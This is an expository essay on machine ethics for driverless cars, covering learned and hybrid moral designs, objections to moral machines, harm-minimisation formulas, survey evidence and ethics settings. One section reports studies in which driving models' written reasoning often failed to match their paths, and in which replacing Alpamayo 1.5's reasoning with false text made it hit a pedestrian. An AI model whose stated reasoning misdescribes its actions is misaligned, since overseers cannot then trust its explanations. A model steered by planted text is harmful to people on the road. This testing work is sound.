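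To evaluate their principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 questions from four fields, one of them driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and there was no question on which a majority disagreed with it. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from. Only two of the eight driving questions were new, so the test provides very little evidence about unforeseen driving situations.

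The learned principle takes whole numbers as its input, and a vehicle would have to produce them from its sensors. In one of the six cases, a bale of hay lies ahead of a driver who is alone, cannot change lanes and will be hit from behind after braking suddenly. The Andersons stipulate that the system can determine all this. They leave time and probability out of the principle and assign them to other components. Their medication robot had an easier task because a doctor entered in advance how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, whereas nobody can enter the equivalent figures for a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

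### Hybrid design

A hybrid design uses rules to limit or guide what the machine learns. Goodall's 2014 paper proposed building one in phases. Engineers would first give vehicles rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as that injuries are preferable to deaths. Later, software would learn from human decisions in real and simulated crashes, within the limits set by the original rules. Finally, the vehicle would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language, so that people could understand and correct a logic too complex to read directly.

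This division is sensible for clear cases, because the boundaries stop the car from learning to prefer a death to a broken arm, however many bad examples it is trained on. But they don't settle choices between comparable harms. For those, the vehicle relies on what it has learned from people's decisions, which in a real crash may be reflexes that involve no moral judgement.

Virtue-based proposals model the vehicle's decisions on the character of a good driver. Wallach and Allen suggested that virtues suit a hybrid approach, because designers can name the traits they want while the machine learns from experience how to exercise them. Dancy made a similar proposal in his reply to Allen. He wrote that a machine should select what a wise or virtuous person would select, but need not follow principles to do so or feel the regret that such a person might feel. He thought a neural network might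 learn this from guided examples, much as children do, and that its makers could then copy the skill directly into other machines.

Copying one trained network to every car would suit a fleet of robotaxis, but it would also spread the network's mistakes. For example, a considerate driver leaves extra room for a wobbling cyclist. A network trained on such drivers might learn to do the same, or it might learn to leave extra room only on wide roads, and the difference would not show until the car met a wobbling cyclist on a narrow one. The car would also need sensors good enough to detect the wobble, and perhaps the child seat on the back of the bicycle, because nobody has specified beforehand which details matter.

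The ethicist Veljko Dubljević proposed a more structured hybrid in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). According to the agent, deed and consequence (ADC) model, people judge an act by combining quick evaluations of the agent's intentions, the deed itself and its consequences. These correspond roughly to the ethical traditions of virtue, duty and utility. A good intention and a good result can partly excuse a bad deed. The Andersons' driver who speeds to a hospital is negative on deed but positive on agent and consequence, while a driver who speeds for fun is negative on both agent and deed, even if nobody gets hurt.

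Dubljević includes the agent because people might exploit a car that only counts lives. He imagines five terrorists in a car who use its harm-minimising software to kill a pedestrian. But an autonomous vehicle's cameras can't detect intent, so it would have to infer bad intent from the way another vehicle moves, which is unreliable, or from how people look, which would be worse. The model also needs weights for cases in which its three parts disagree, and those have to come from somebody's theory or from surveys.

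### Driving models that write out their reasoning

By 2025 some driving software was producing explanations of the kind Goodall had wanted. The chip company NVIDIA builds a family of vision-language-action models called Alpamayo, which take in camera images, write a short account of what the car should do and why, and then output a path. When it announced one of the 2026 models, NVIDIA said the hardest problems in driving are rare, complex situations that are difficult to anticipate and train for. This motive resembles the first premise of the argument for moral reasoning.

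These models can now run in a moving car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to path for Alpamayo 2 Edge. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels between two and three metres in that time. The model saves time by writing reasoning only when needed. According to *NVIDIA Releases Open Reasoning Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, developers run the larger Alpamayo 2 Super in the cloud to help train smaller models.

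*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's account of an earlier model, explains what the reasoning covers. The training data included 700,000 video clips in which people or other AI models had labelled what the car did and why. For each clip, they chose at most one decision about speed and at most one about steering from a fixed list of fifteen, such as yielding, following the car ahead or changing lanes. The list of causes was open-ended and included nearby road users, traffic lights, lane markings, the route and the weather. In a typical reasoning trace, the car stops at an all-way stop sign and yields because a black SUV and a white pickup truck are already in the intersection.

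Neither list contains a moral consideration as such. Yielding to a pedestrian follows a norm that protects people, but the trace applies the norm without weighing it against anything. NVIDIA's labelling rules would tend to remove such weighing if it appeared, because they favour the immediate cause over background conditions and treat a bare "due to traffic rules" as superficial. Later training penalises the model for any collision, and the published formula uses the same yes-or-no term whether the car hits a pedestrian or a parked van. In Moor's terms, the model is an implicit ethical agent that describes its driving. Engineers could add moral considerations to the traces, but this would be worthwhile only if the written reasoning affects the car's path.

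Evidence is mixed on whether a driving model's written reasoning affects how it drives. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of four driving models while keeping the images the same. To isolate the effect of meaning, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning the same. Changing the meaning shifted the path of one model, Alpamayo 1.5, 14% to 19% as much as blanking its cameras did. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler affected two others, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did.

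When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Some of those mismatches may not be real contradictions, since a car that moves left around an obstacle and then returns to the middle of its lane can end up on either side. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, even though the content of its text had little influence on the path, so an explanation can describe a manoeuvre correctly without having caused it.

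*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect in a simulator. On an empty road, the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text about a car ahead, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. ORION's text also affected its driving, but the meaning of the text mattered little. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened ORION's planned path about twice as much as a coherent reason for braking did. Alpamayo had not trained on simulated images, so it probably relied on the text more than it would on a real road, and the researchers treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. This greater reliance on text may explain much of the difference from the results of Manalu and colleagues, who used real footage.

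Models that reason better in words do not reliably drive better either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene were affecting the car and what would change if those objects were different. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, answer accuracy had no statistical relationship to the accuracy of the paths they planned for the altered scenes.

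Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of false reasoning text about a person. They put a pedestrian near the kerb, where Alpamayo 1.5 would normally have stopped, and replaced its reasoning with a statement that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It hit a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four trials, but when a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. Moral considerations in the text can make a difference only if the text influences the driving, but then a false sentence can override what the cameras show.

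## The case against moral machines

People who object to moral machines make three claims, sometimes without separating them: that machines cannot reason morally, that they should not, and that they need not, because something simpler would do. A person can hold any one of these without the others. For instance, someone who thinks that machines cannot reason morally may also think that driving requires moral reasoning, and would then have to oppose driverless vehicles altogether.

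### Whether safe design is enough

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) mostly argued that machines need not reason morally. They examined six reasons researchers had given for building robots that do, including preventing harm and winning public trust, and found none adequate.

On harm, they pointed out that engineers already know how to deal with dangerous machines. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people normally keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. If a robot might hurt someone, its makers can add safety features or restrict where it operates. They would call such a robot "safe" rather than "moral", because calling it moral encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

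They also distinguished between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Corti, for example, is software that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether a heart attack is likely. Lives depend on its estimate, but a human operator decides how to act on it.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that this arrangement depends on the operator having time to decide, which nobody has when a car must brake in an emergency. They add that safety is not a sufficient guide when one person's safety conflicts with another's. In the earlier example of the car rounding a bend, braking in lane was safest for the passenger and steering into the barrier was safest for everyone else, so an instruction to be safe would not determine which the car should do.

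This reply shows that somebody has to make a value judgement, but not that the car does. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is inevitable, swerves into the lane with fewer. They class it as an explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, because its makers programmed it to maximise happiness. But an engineer who had never heard of utilitarianism could write the rule as "hit as few people as possible", and the car would behave the same way. Formosa and Ryan accept, as Moor did, that some cases are marginal.

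Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also suggested restricting the surroundings of machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but the program couldn't hurt anyone because all it did was play Go. Robbins later applied the idea to cars. As Formosa and Ryan describe it, cars would drive in closed zones that had markings they could read in any weather and excluded human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would be left with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that a car inside could still break down in front of another. Robotaxi companies use a looser version, keeping each car to a limited area. This reduces the number of strange situations the car meets, but the area still has pedestrians in it.

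Public trust is a weaker reason for building moral machines, and some of their supporters agree. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked whether the public was supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the development process, and thought it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and also expect people to trust them. Formosa and Ryan answer that trust can mean confidence about what something will do, or an understanding of why it acts. Moral reasoning might make a car's actions easier to understand but harder to predict. Predictability is probably more useful to a pedestrian at a crossing, and a car that always brakes is easier to predict than one that weighs her safety against that of the cyclist behind it.

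*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from its eight co-authors, who often disagreed with one another. Alan Winfield doubted that moral reasoning would increase trust, and noted that nobody had run the field trials that could settle the matter. Fabio Fossa saw three options for autonomous cars: ban them, build them without any moral sensitivity, or build them with it. He preferred the third, but conceded that a car without moral sensitivity would not necessarily be unsafe.

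Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also rejected the hope that machines would reason better than people. If a car drove off a cliff and killed its one passenger to save five people in another car, they wrote, people would still disagree about whether it had done the right thing. That is true, but the car has to do something, and Formosa and Ryan point out that people constantly make decisions that others disagree about. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. Winfield thought this premature, because in 2019 only a handful of laboratory prototypes reasoned about ethics and nobody had begun to develop a commercial one.

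### Rules and right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two objections to autonomous weapons that are intended to hold no matter how much the technology improves.

The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets the argument out in steps:

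1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify it.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise comes from philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy and John McDowell. McDowell thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. For example, a rule against crossing a solid white line usually works well, but not when a child falls off a bicycle in front of the car. Engineers can add an exception for that, but McDowell would expect the revised rule to fail in another case.

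Philosophical Disquisitions was more doubtful about the first premise. Engineers can have a machine infer principles from a large set of examples instead of writing the list themselves. This objection has become stronger since 2015, because cars with learned planners, like Waymo's, now drive on public roads. Even Dancy, in his reply to Allen, thought a neural network might learn to choose wisely. But the objection does not establish that such a network has moral judgement, which on some views also requires consciousness or practical wisdom.

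The blog post also raised the difficulty that a machine without moral judgement might still do less wrong than a person who has it. It described a hypothetical soldier whose judgement is sound but who is slow and often misreads the situation, and so selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would choose wrongly 200 times and the weapon 50 times, so anyone who prefers the soldier must think that sound judgement is worth 150 extra wrongful attacks.

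Purves and colleagues offer a second objection to explain why someone might still hesitate. On their reading, just war theory requires soldiers to act for the right reasons as well as to attack the right targets. They compare an autonomous weapon to a soldier who fights out of racism, and to a sociopath who cannot appreciate moral reasons. An army that recruited sociopaths as a matter of policy would trouble most people, even if the recruits obeyed every rule.

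*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon's inability to act for either right or wrong reasons can make it preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act well. The same is true on the road, where human drivers are sometimes angry or showing off.

### Weapons compared with cars

Purves and colleagues hoped that their objections would not apply to peaceful machines such as driverless cars, though they allowed that any sound objection to autonomous weapons might apply to them too. The argument about rules clearly does apply, because if software cannot contain moral judgement, the software in a driverless car cannot either.

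The argument about right reasons applies only partly to autonomous vehicles. People don't usually care much about motives in traffic. A driver who stops at a crossing only to protect her paintwork still does everything the pedestrian needs. Philosophers ask about a soldier's intention because killing in war is deliberate, whereas a car's purpose is to transport people. But when some harm is unavoidable, the car's planning software may determine who dies, and it then lacks a moral reason just as an autonomous weapon does.

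The argument therefore counts against both autonomous weapons and autonomous cars, or against neither, but it can carry less weight against cars. Purves and colleagues did not ask for an absolute ban even on weapons, because they thought the absence of right reasons was a strong consideration that others could outweigh, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. A car that prevented enough deaths could outweigh it more easily, since choosing whom to kill is a small and unwanted part of what the car does. In November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

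Winfield suggests looking for the right reasons in a robot's designers, who have intentions even though the robot does not. In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, he describes a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole, and says that the intention makes the act ethical. If a car brakes for a child because its engineers wanted to protect children, then somebody acted for the right reason, although months earlier. This argument works for situations the engineers had in mind, but it is less convincing when the planner has learned a response that none of them considered.

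### Who stands behind the decision

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues from a thought experiment that has little to do with how software works. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment the father will most likely live for another decade in worse health, and without it his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a garage's advice about his engine. Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam seems shallow, and if he comes to regret the decision, he cannot pass the regret on to the app.

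Sparrow argues that other people can solve some problems for us, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. Someone who has lived through a similar decision can "stand behind" their words, while someone else might say the same thing glibly. A machine has no life through which it could show that it understands what is at stake, and Sparrow struggles to imagine one feeling remorse. He concludes that the designers of AI, or perhaps its users, face the ethical dilemmas.

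Much of the case against moral machines concerns advice, which cars don't give. A pedestrian needs to know whether a car will stop, and she can know that without judging whether it is wise. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, so he doesn't object to designing cars that choose better. The Andersons, who have spent years trying to build ethical machines, agree with him about blame. They write in Poulsen and colleagues' paper that machines lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible, and that the people who design and build them should take the blame. Their remaining disagreement with Sparrow is partly about whether to call a machine ethical if it chooses well but cannot feel remorse.

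The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots would need to respond appropriately when people blame them. After a fatal crash, a robotaxi company can do something similar by changing the planner in every car it operates, whereas a remorseful driver can change only their own driving. This might prevent another such crash, but the victim's family might also reasonably want someone to feel remorse.

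Sparrow's view raises the harder question of what dilemma the engineers face. An engineer who sets a weight is choosing a policy for many possible crashes, involving people she will never meet. Francis and Karhu argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do. One reason they give is that people can know in advance how the machine will behave and may act differently as a result. A policy of never swerving for people who run onto a motorway might deter some of them. If Francis and Karhu are right, engineers cannot choose a policy simply by asking what a good driver would do.

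Sparrow holds that designers, users or both are responsible for whatever the machine does in circumstances they could not anticipate, and that this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, a response to his earlier argument about weapons, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question and ask instead whether the technology redistributes risk fairly. That question seems more useful for cars, because it can be answered before anyone has died.

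### Being killed by a calculation

Some people feel that it is degrading to die because a machine decided it, however good the decision. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay by a campaigner for robot arms control, claims that almost everyone who considers the idea of machines deciding to kill finds it abhorrent. But Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier.

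Their own answer is that soldiers have a kind of contract with one another. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other humans, so an army that sends a machine instead breaks the contract and disrespects the people it targets. This explanation doesn't transfer to the road, because pedestrians haven't given anyone permission to attack them. Sparrow's earlier paper *Robots and respect* also looks for the source of the intuition in the ethics of war. According to Formosa and Ryan, he thinks using such weapons expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity. That doesn't apply to driverless cars either, because they have no enemy.

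The two cases do both involve calculation. The philosopher Linda Eggert, who discusses killer robots and self-driving cars together, notes that critics of the cars typically warn that algorithms will "calculatedly sacrifice some people to save others". Suppose that the car in the earlier example mounts the pavement and kills the bystander because its software predicted fewer deaths than if it braked in lane. Her family might say that she was treated as just a number in someone else's calculation.

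Formosa and Ryan think it is better to take moral considerations into account before a life-and-death decision, as an autonomous vehicle could, than to act on instinct. They describe a driver who must suddenly choose between hitting a child and swerving into a tree, which would be fatal, and who has no time to think. But one point in favor of the reflex is that if a startled driver hits you, nobody decided that you would be hit, whereas if the vehicle's planning software does, somebody may have approved a formula that selected you.

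If a human driver had ten seconds to think, made the same calculation as the planner and then drove onto the pavement, that might seem just as disrespectful to the bystander. In that case, the objection is to trading one person's life against others', whoever does it, and has nothing to do with machines. A planner that chose at random would not rank anybody, but it is hard to see why the bystander's family would feel that it had treated her with more respect.

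Whether a formula respects dignity also depends on what it counts. A formula that discounts the lives of old people treats them as worth less than others, but one that counts everyone's risk equally does not. Dignity is therefore a good reason to keep some facts, such as age, out of the formula, but a poor reason to prefer human reflexes, since a driver's instinct may respond to what a person looks like. The objection from dignity hardly applies to a planner like Mosaic, whose emergency braking does not compare people.

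### Cannot, should not and need not

The claim that machines cannot reason morally holds only if moral reasoning requires something as demanding as remorse and a life of one's own, as Sparrow believes it does. No car on the road meets that standard. The arguments above do not rule out a machine that reasons morally in the weaker sense of weighing moral considerations and acting on the result. Even a car that cannot reason morally might kill fewer people than drivers who can, so this inability alone does not justify keeping such cars off the road. The claim that machines should not make these decisions still counts, but saving lives could outweigh it.

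The claim that cars need not reason morally holds up best. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, supports it even though he believes that artificial agents will need moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move around freely. For cars in trolley-type dilemmas, he would have the law constrain the programming, and would most likely have the car reason only about the facts. Burri similarly argues, in a passage quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, that a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral deliberator if a conscientious officer deploys it only where it can recognise that an attack is permissible.

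A robotaxi company can imitate that officer by choosing the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars operate. The comparison is imperfect because a moving car has no equivalent of holding fire. The people who build the car must therefore make the remaining value judgements, and they will not foresee every situation in which those judgements apply. Their limited foresight is still the best argument for putting moral reasoning in the vehicle. But defenders of this argument have yet to describe a crash in which such reasoning would clearly choose better than a cost function with well-chosen weights. In Formosa and Ryan's case of the child and the tree, a weight on each person's risk would settle the choice in whichever direction the builders had decided.

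## Minimising total harm

If engineers can settle a forced choice by putting a weight on each person's risk, somebody has to choose the weights. Consequentialists, who judge actions and policies by their results, usually propose giving everyone the same weight. A vehicle that minimises harm then picks the manoeuvre m for which this sum is smallest:

H(m) = p₁(m) × s₁(m) + p₂(m) × s₂(m) + … + pₙ(m) × sₙ(m)

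Here n is the number of people whom any of the manoeuvres could hurt, pᵢ(m) is the probability that manoeuvre m harms person i, and sᵢ(m) is the severity of that harm. In the example of the car rounding the bend, death is the only harm and has a severity of 1. Mounting the pavement gives the lowest sum, 0.42, and leaves the bystander with a 40% chance of dying.

With 15 candidate paths and ten people nearby, the formula requires the software to estimate 150 probabilities and 150 severities each time it plans. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019), a review, warns that slow or inaccurate perception could prevent a vehicle from working out every outcome in time.

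### Not knowing who you will be

Defenders of the rule argue that even the bystander had reason to accept it beforehand. The philosopher John Rawls asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) applies a simplified version to driverless cars. People who did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians would want the car to save the greater number, because that gives them a better chance of surviving.

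Four people are at risk in the example. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has about a 15% chance of dying if the car brakes, 12.5% if it hits the barrier and 10.5% if it mounts the pavement. For any number of people, that person's risk is the total risk divided by the number of people, so the option with the lowest total also gives that person the lowest risk.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, use the same reasoning against maximin. In their example, a car can either continue, with a 0.9 probability of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 probability of killing each of three passers-by. Maximin favours swerving, because nobody's risk then exceeds 0.6. But someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 0.225 chance of dying if the car continues and a 0.45 chance if it swerves.

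The arithmetic assumes that each person is equally likely to be any of the people in a crash, but real people know roughly who they will be. A man who walks everywhere gets no benefit when cars mount pavements to protect their passengers, and his own risk goes up.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) relied on a similar idea. Its ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reasoned that such programming reduces the risk "to every single road user in equal measure" (quoted in *What should AI see?*, 2022). In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission contrasts this with shooting down a hijacked airliner, which Germany's constitutional court had ruled out. The people on the plane are identifiable,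 while programmers do not know who the victims of a future crash will be.

That explains why the programming singles nobody out. But the programming does not lower everyone's risk equally if the rule moves danger from the road to the pavement. The commission's ninth rule also forbids people who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing uninvolved people. This would presumably rule out mounting the pavement in the example, even though that option has the lowest total harm.

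### The 2016 surveys

Most people approve of minimising harm when researchers ask about it in general terms. The best-known evidence is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (*Science*, 2016). They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 and paid each participant 25 cents. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, gives the total as 1,928 participants, all US residents.

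| Survey | People | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | One passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | One passenger or between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, with someone else riding along | Likelihood of buying: 19 if the car minimises deaths, 50 if it protects passengers |
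| 4 | 267 | Sharing 100 points among algorithms | Sacrificing the passenger for ten people got 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Making the sacrifice a legal requirement | Average agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under government regulation | Likelihood of buying: 21 with regulation, 59 without |

The likelihoods and points are medians on scales that run up to 100. In the first survey, participants rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). The median rating was 85, but only 67% expected cars to be programmed to minimise deaths. In the third survey, participants still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not when they imagined a family member in the car with them, but their likelihood of buying such a car fell to 19.

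Support for regulation was low even in the most favourable cases. In the fifth survey, agreement was highest for a law that would make algorithms sacrifice the passenger to save ten people, but it probably averaged between 33 and 46. In the sixth, participants imagined riding alone, with a relative or with their child, and even those who imagined riding alone gave government regulation an average of only about 42.

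Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person is better off in a car that protects its passengers, whatever everyone else does, but more people die if everyone rides in one. Regulation is the usual solution to such problems, but here it might put people off driverless cars altogether.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a million human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year, a million driverless cars that always protect their passengers cause 11, and a million that minimise total harm cause 10. If 60% of a million drivers switch to protective cars, about 47 people die a year. If a law requires harm minimisation and only 20% switch, 82 die. The psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that cars which always protect their passengers would still reduce accidents because they won't speed, drive drunk or text. A consequentialist therefore has a reason not to require harm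 minimisation by law, at least while people can still choose to drive themselves.

The surveys are better evidence of what people morally approve of than of what they will buy. The participants were not representative, and few could have had experience choosing a driverless car. The scenarios also made death certain. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) replaced certain death with a risk of injury. Most participants still programmed the car to save five pedestrians rather than the driver, although the size of the risk affected their choices. In a representative German survey by Krügel and others, participants accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the dilemma is milder when nobody is certain to die.

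Robotaxis also weaken the argument about buyers. A passenger doesn't choose the car's planning software and probably never learns how it weighs her life. The company chooses the software, and has to worry about pedestrians' families as well as its customers.

### One setting for everyone

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that requiring the same ethics setting in every car is in everyone's interest. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides about their paper, repeats their example of three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1 if both cars minimise deaths and 1.5 if both protect their own occupants.

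These figures fit a crash in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and only one car's occupants can survive. Cars that minimise deaths always sacrifice the person who is alone. With selfish settings, whichever car can choose the outcome saves its own occupants. If each car is equally likely to be the one that can choose, one person dies half the time and two people die the other half. Each of the three people is equally likely to be in any seat, so each has a 1/3 chance of dying if the cars minimise deaths and a 1/2 chance if they have selfish settings.

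Gogoll and Müller call their typical road user Johanna. On the same assumptions, the table gives her chance of dying when the two cars can have different settings.

| | Other car minimises deaths | Other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna's car protects its occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The selfish setting lowers Johanna's chance of dying by 1/6, whatever the other car does. Everyone else has the same incentive, so if people choose their own settings, they all end up with a 1/2 chance of dying instead of 1/3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law banning the selfish setting solves it, because no one can then gain by being the exception.

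But this holds only if Johanna is equally likely to take any seat. A commuter who always travels alone would die in every crash of this kind under the mandatory setting, and in only half of them if all the cars were selfish. The table gives her no reason to prefer the law, though she might have other reasons, such as sometimes being a pedestrian.

Savulescu and colleagues also oppose letting people freely choose their cars' settings. They expect people to program their cars to save their own families or people like themselves. They would let governments use incentives or even coercion to get safer settings adopted.

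### Letting the owner choose

The philosopher Jason Millar wrote in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that the debate had neglected the question of who should decide. He described his own example, the tunnel problem, in The Conversation. You are in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls at the entrance to a tunnel. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you.

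Harm minimisation can't decide between killing a car's occupant and killing a child, because one person dies either way. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Millar draws on medical ethics to propose letting buyers choose their own ethics settings. The comparison with medicine is convincing if you would rather die than have your car kill a child, because that resembles a patient refusing treatment. But if you choose to protect yourself, the danger falls on the child, who has not consented.

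Contissa and colleagues turned the idea into a device they call the ethical knob. A passenger can set it to altruistic, impartial or egoistic mode. If the passenger's life is not at stake, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

Their main argument for the knob is legal. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to escape a serious danger they did not create, provided that the harm is proportionate to the danger. A driver who stays on course to save her own life may be able to use this defence, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer is in no danger, and it is doubtful whether the defence covers someone who kills one person to save another. The knob gives the choice to the passenger, who is at risk. However, the defence requires a present danger, and the passenger sets the knob before there is one, so the defence may not apply.

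The knob can also take any position between the extremes. If x is the weight on the passenger's life, the weight on a third party's life is 1 − x. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and continuing has a 0.9 probability of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for continuing, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.7, the weighted risk of continuing is 0.28 and the car continues, although a car that weighted both lives equally would swerve.

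A small turn of the knob can change what the car does. In the example of the bend, an impartial car mounts the pavement, but one with x at 0.45 steers into the barrier. If the passenger sets x to 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian with certainty to avoid a 10% chance of killing the passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this should be legal and leave each legal system to set a limit. They would also have selfish passengers pay more for insurance.

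In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) found evidence that letting buyers choose their car's ethics setting would increase sales. They surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Before hearing about ethics settings, 74% of the UK group and 82% of the Japanese group said they were likely to buy a driverless car. Only 47% of the UK group would buy one if every car had to protect its occupants, and 60% of the Japanese group would buy one if every car had to protect pedestrians. About 77% of the UK group and 79% of the Japanese group would buy at least one of the three types on offer, which included cars that save the most people.

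Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that owner choice would probably save the most lives by getting more people out of ordinary cars. Savulescu also co-wrote this paper, so he has defended both sides, although the later paper allows for a mandatory setting once driverless cars have replaced the rest. The figures support the conclusion only indirectly, because people said whether they would buy each type of car if all cars were the same. Some might feel differently about sharing the road with a neighbour's car set to protect its occupants.

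*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether mandatory or personal. This position has the same problem as Daimler's refusal to weigh lives, because the car's default will still be safer for some people than for others.

### Injuries and deaths

The formula requires a number for the severity of every injury. Suppose a car will certainly kill a pedestrian unless it swerves in front of a bus, in which case twelve bus passengers will each break a leg. If a death has a severity of 1 and a broken leg 0.1, swerving scores 1.2, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian. If a broken leg has a severity of 0.05 instead, swerving scores 0.6, so the car swerves.

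Goodall's proposed rule that injuries are preferable to deaths reflects what many people would say, that no number of broken legs is worth a life. But if the rule is absolute, a car would have to leave any number of people paralysed to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a death.

Contissa and colleagues consider a choice between injuring one pedestrian, who would lose the use of both legs (severity 0.6), and injuring three passers-by, who would each lose the use of one leg (severity 0.3 each). Minimising total harm means injuring the pedestrian, because 0.6 is less than the passers-by's combined 0.9. They think one could argue for spreading the injuries more equally, but call that conclusion very debatable.

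Health economists already use a scale, the quality-adjusted life year, that combines the length and quality of life. Savulescu and colleagues point out that it gives priority to younger people, and that utilitarians often give priority to people without disabilities. A car that used this scale would no longer count harm to everyone equally, and it would break the German commission's ban on distinguishing people by age or physical condition.

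### Helmets and sturdy cars

Lin's case of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet, raises a problem for harm minimisation even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a car must hit one of them, and the impact would have a 40% chance of killing the rider with the helmet and a 60% chance of killing the other. Minimising harm would mean hitting the helmeted rider, which penalises her for taking a precaution.

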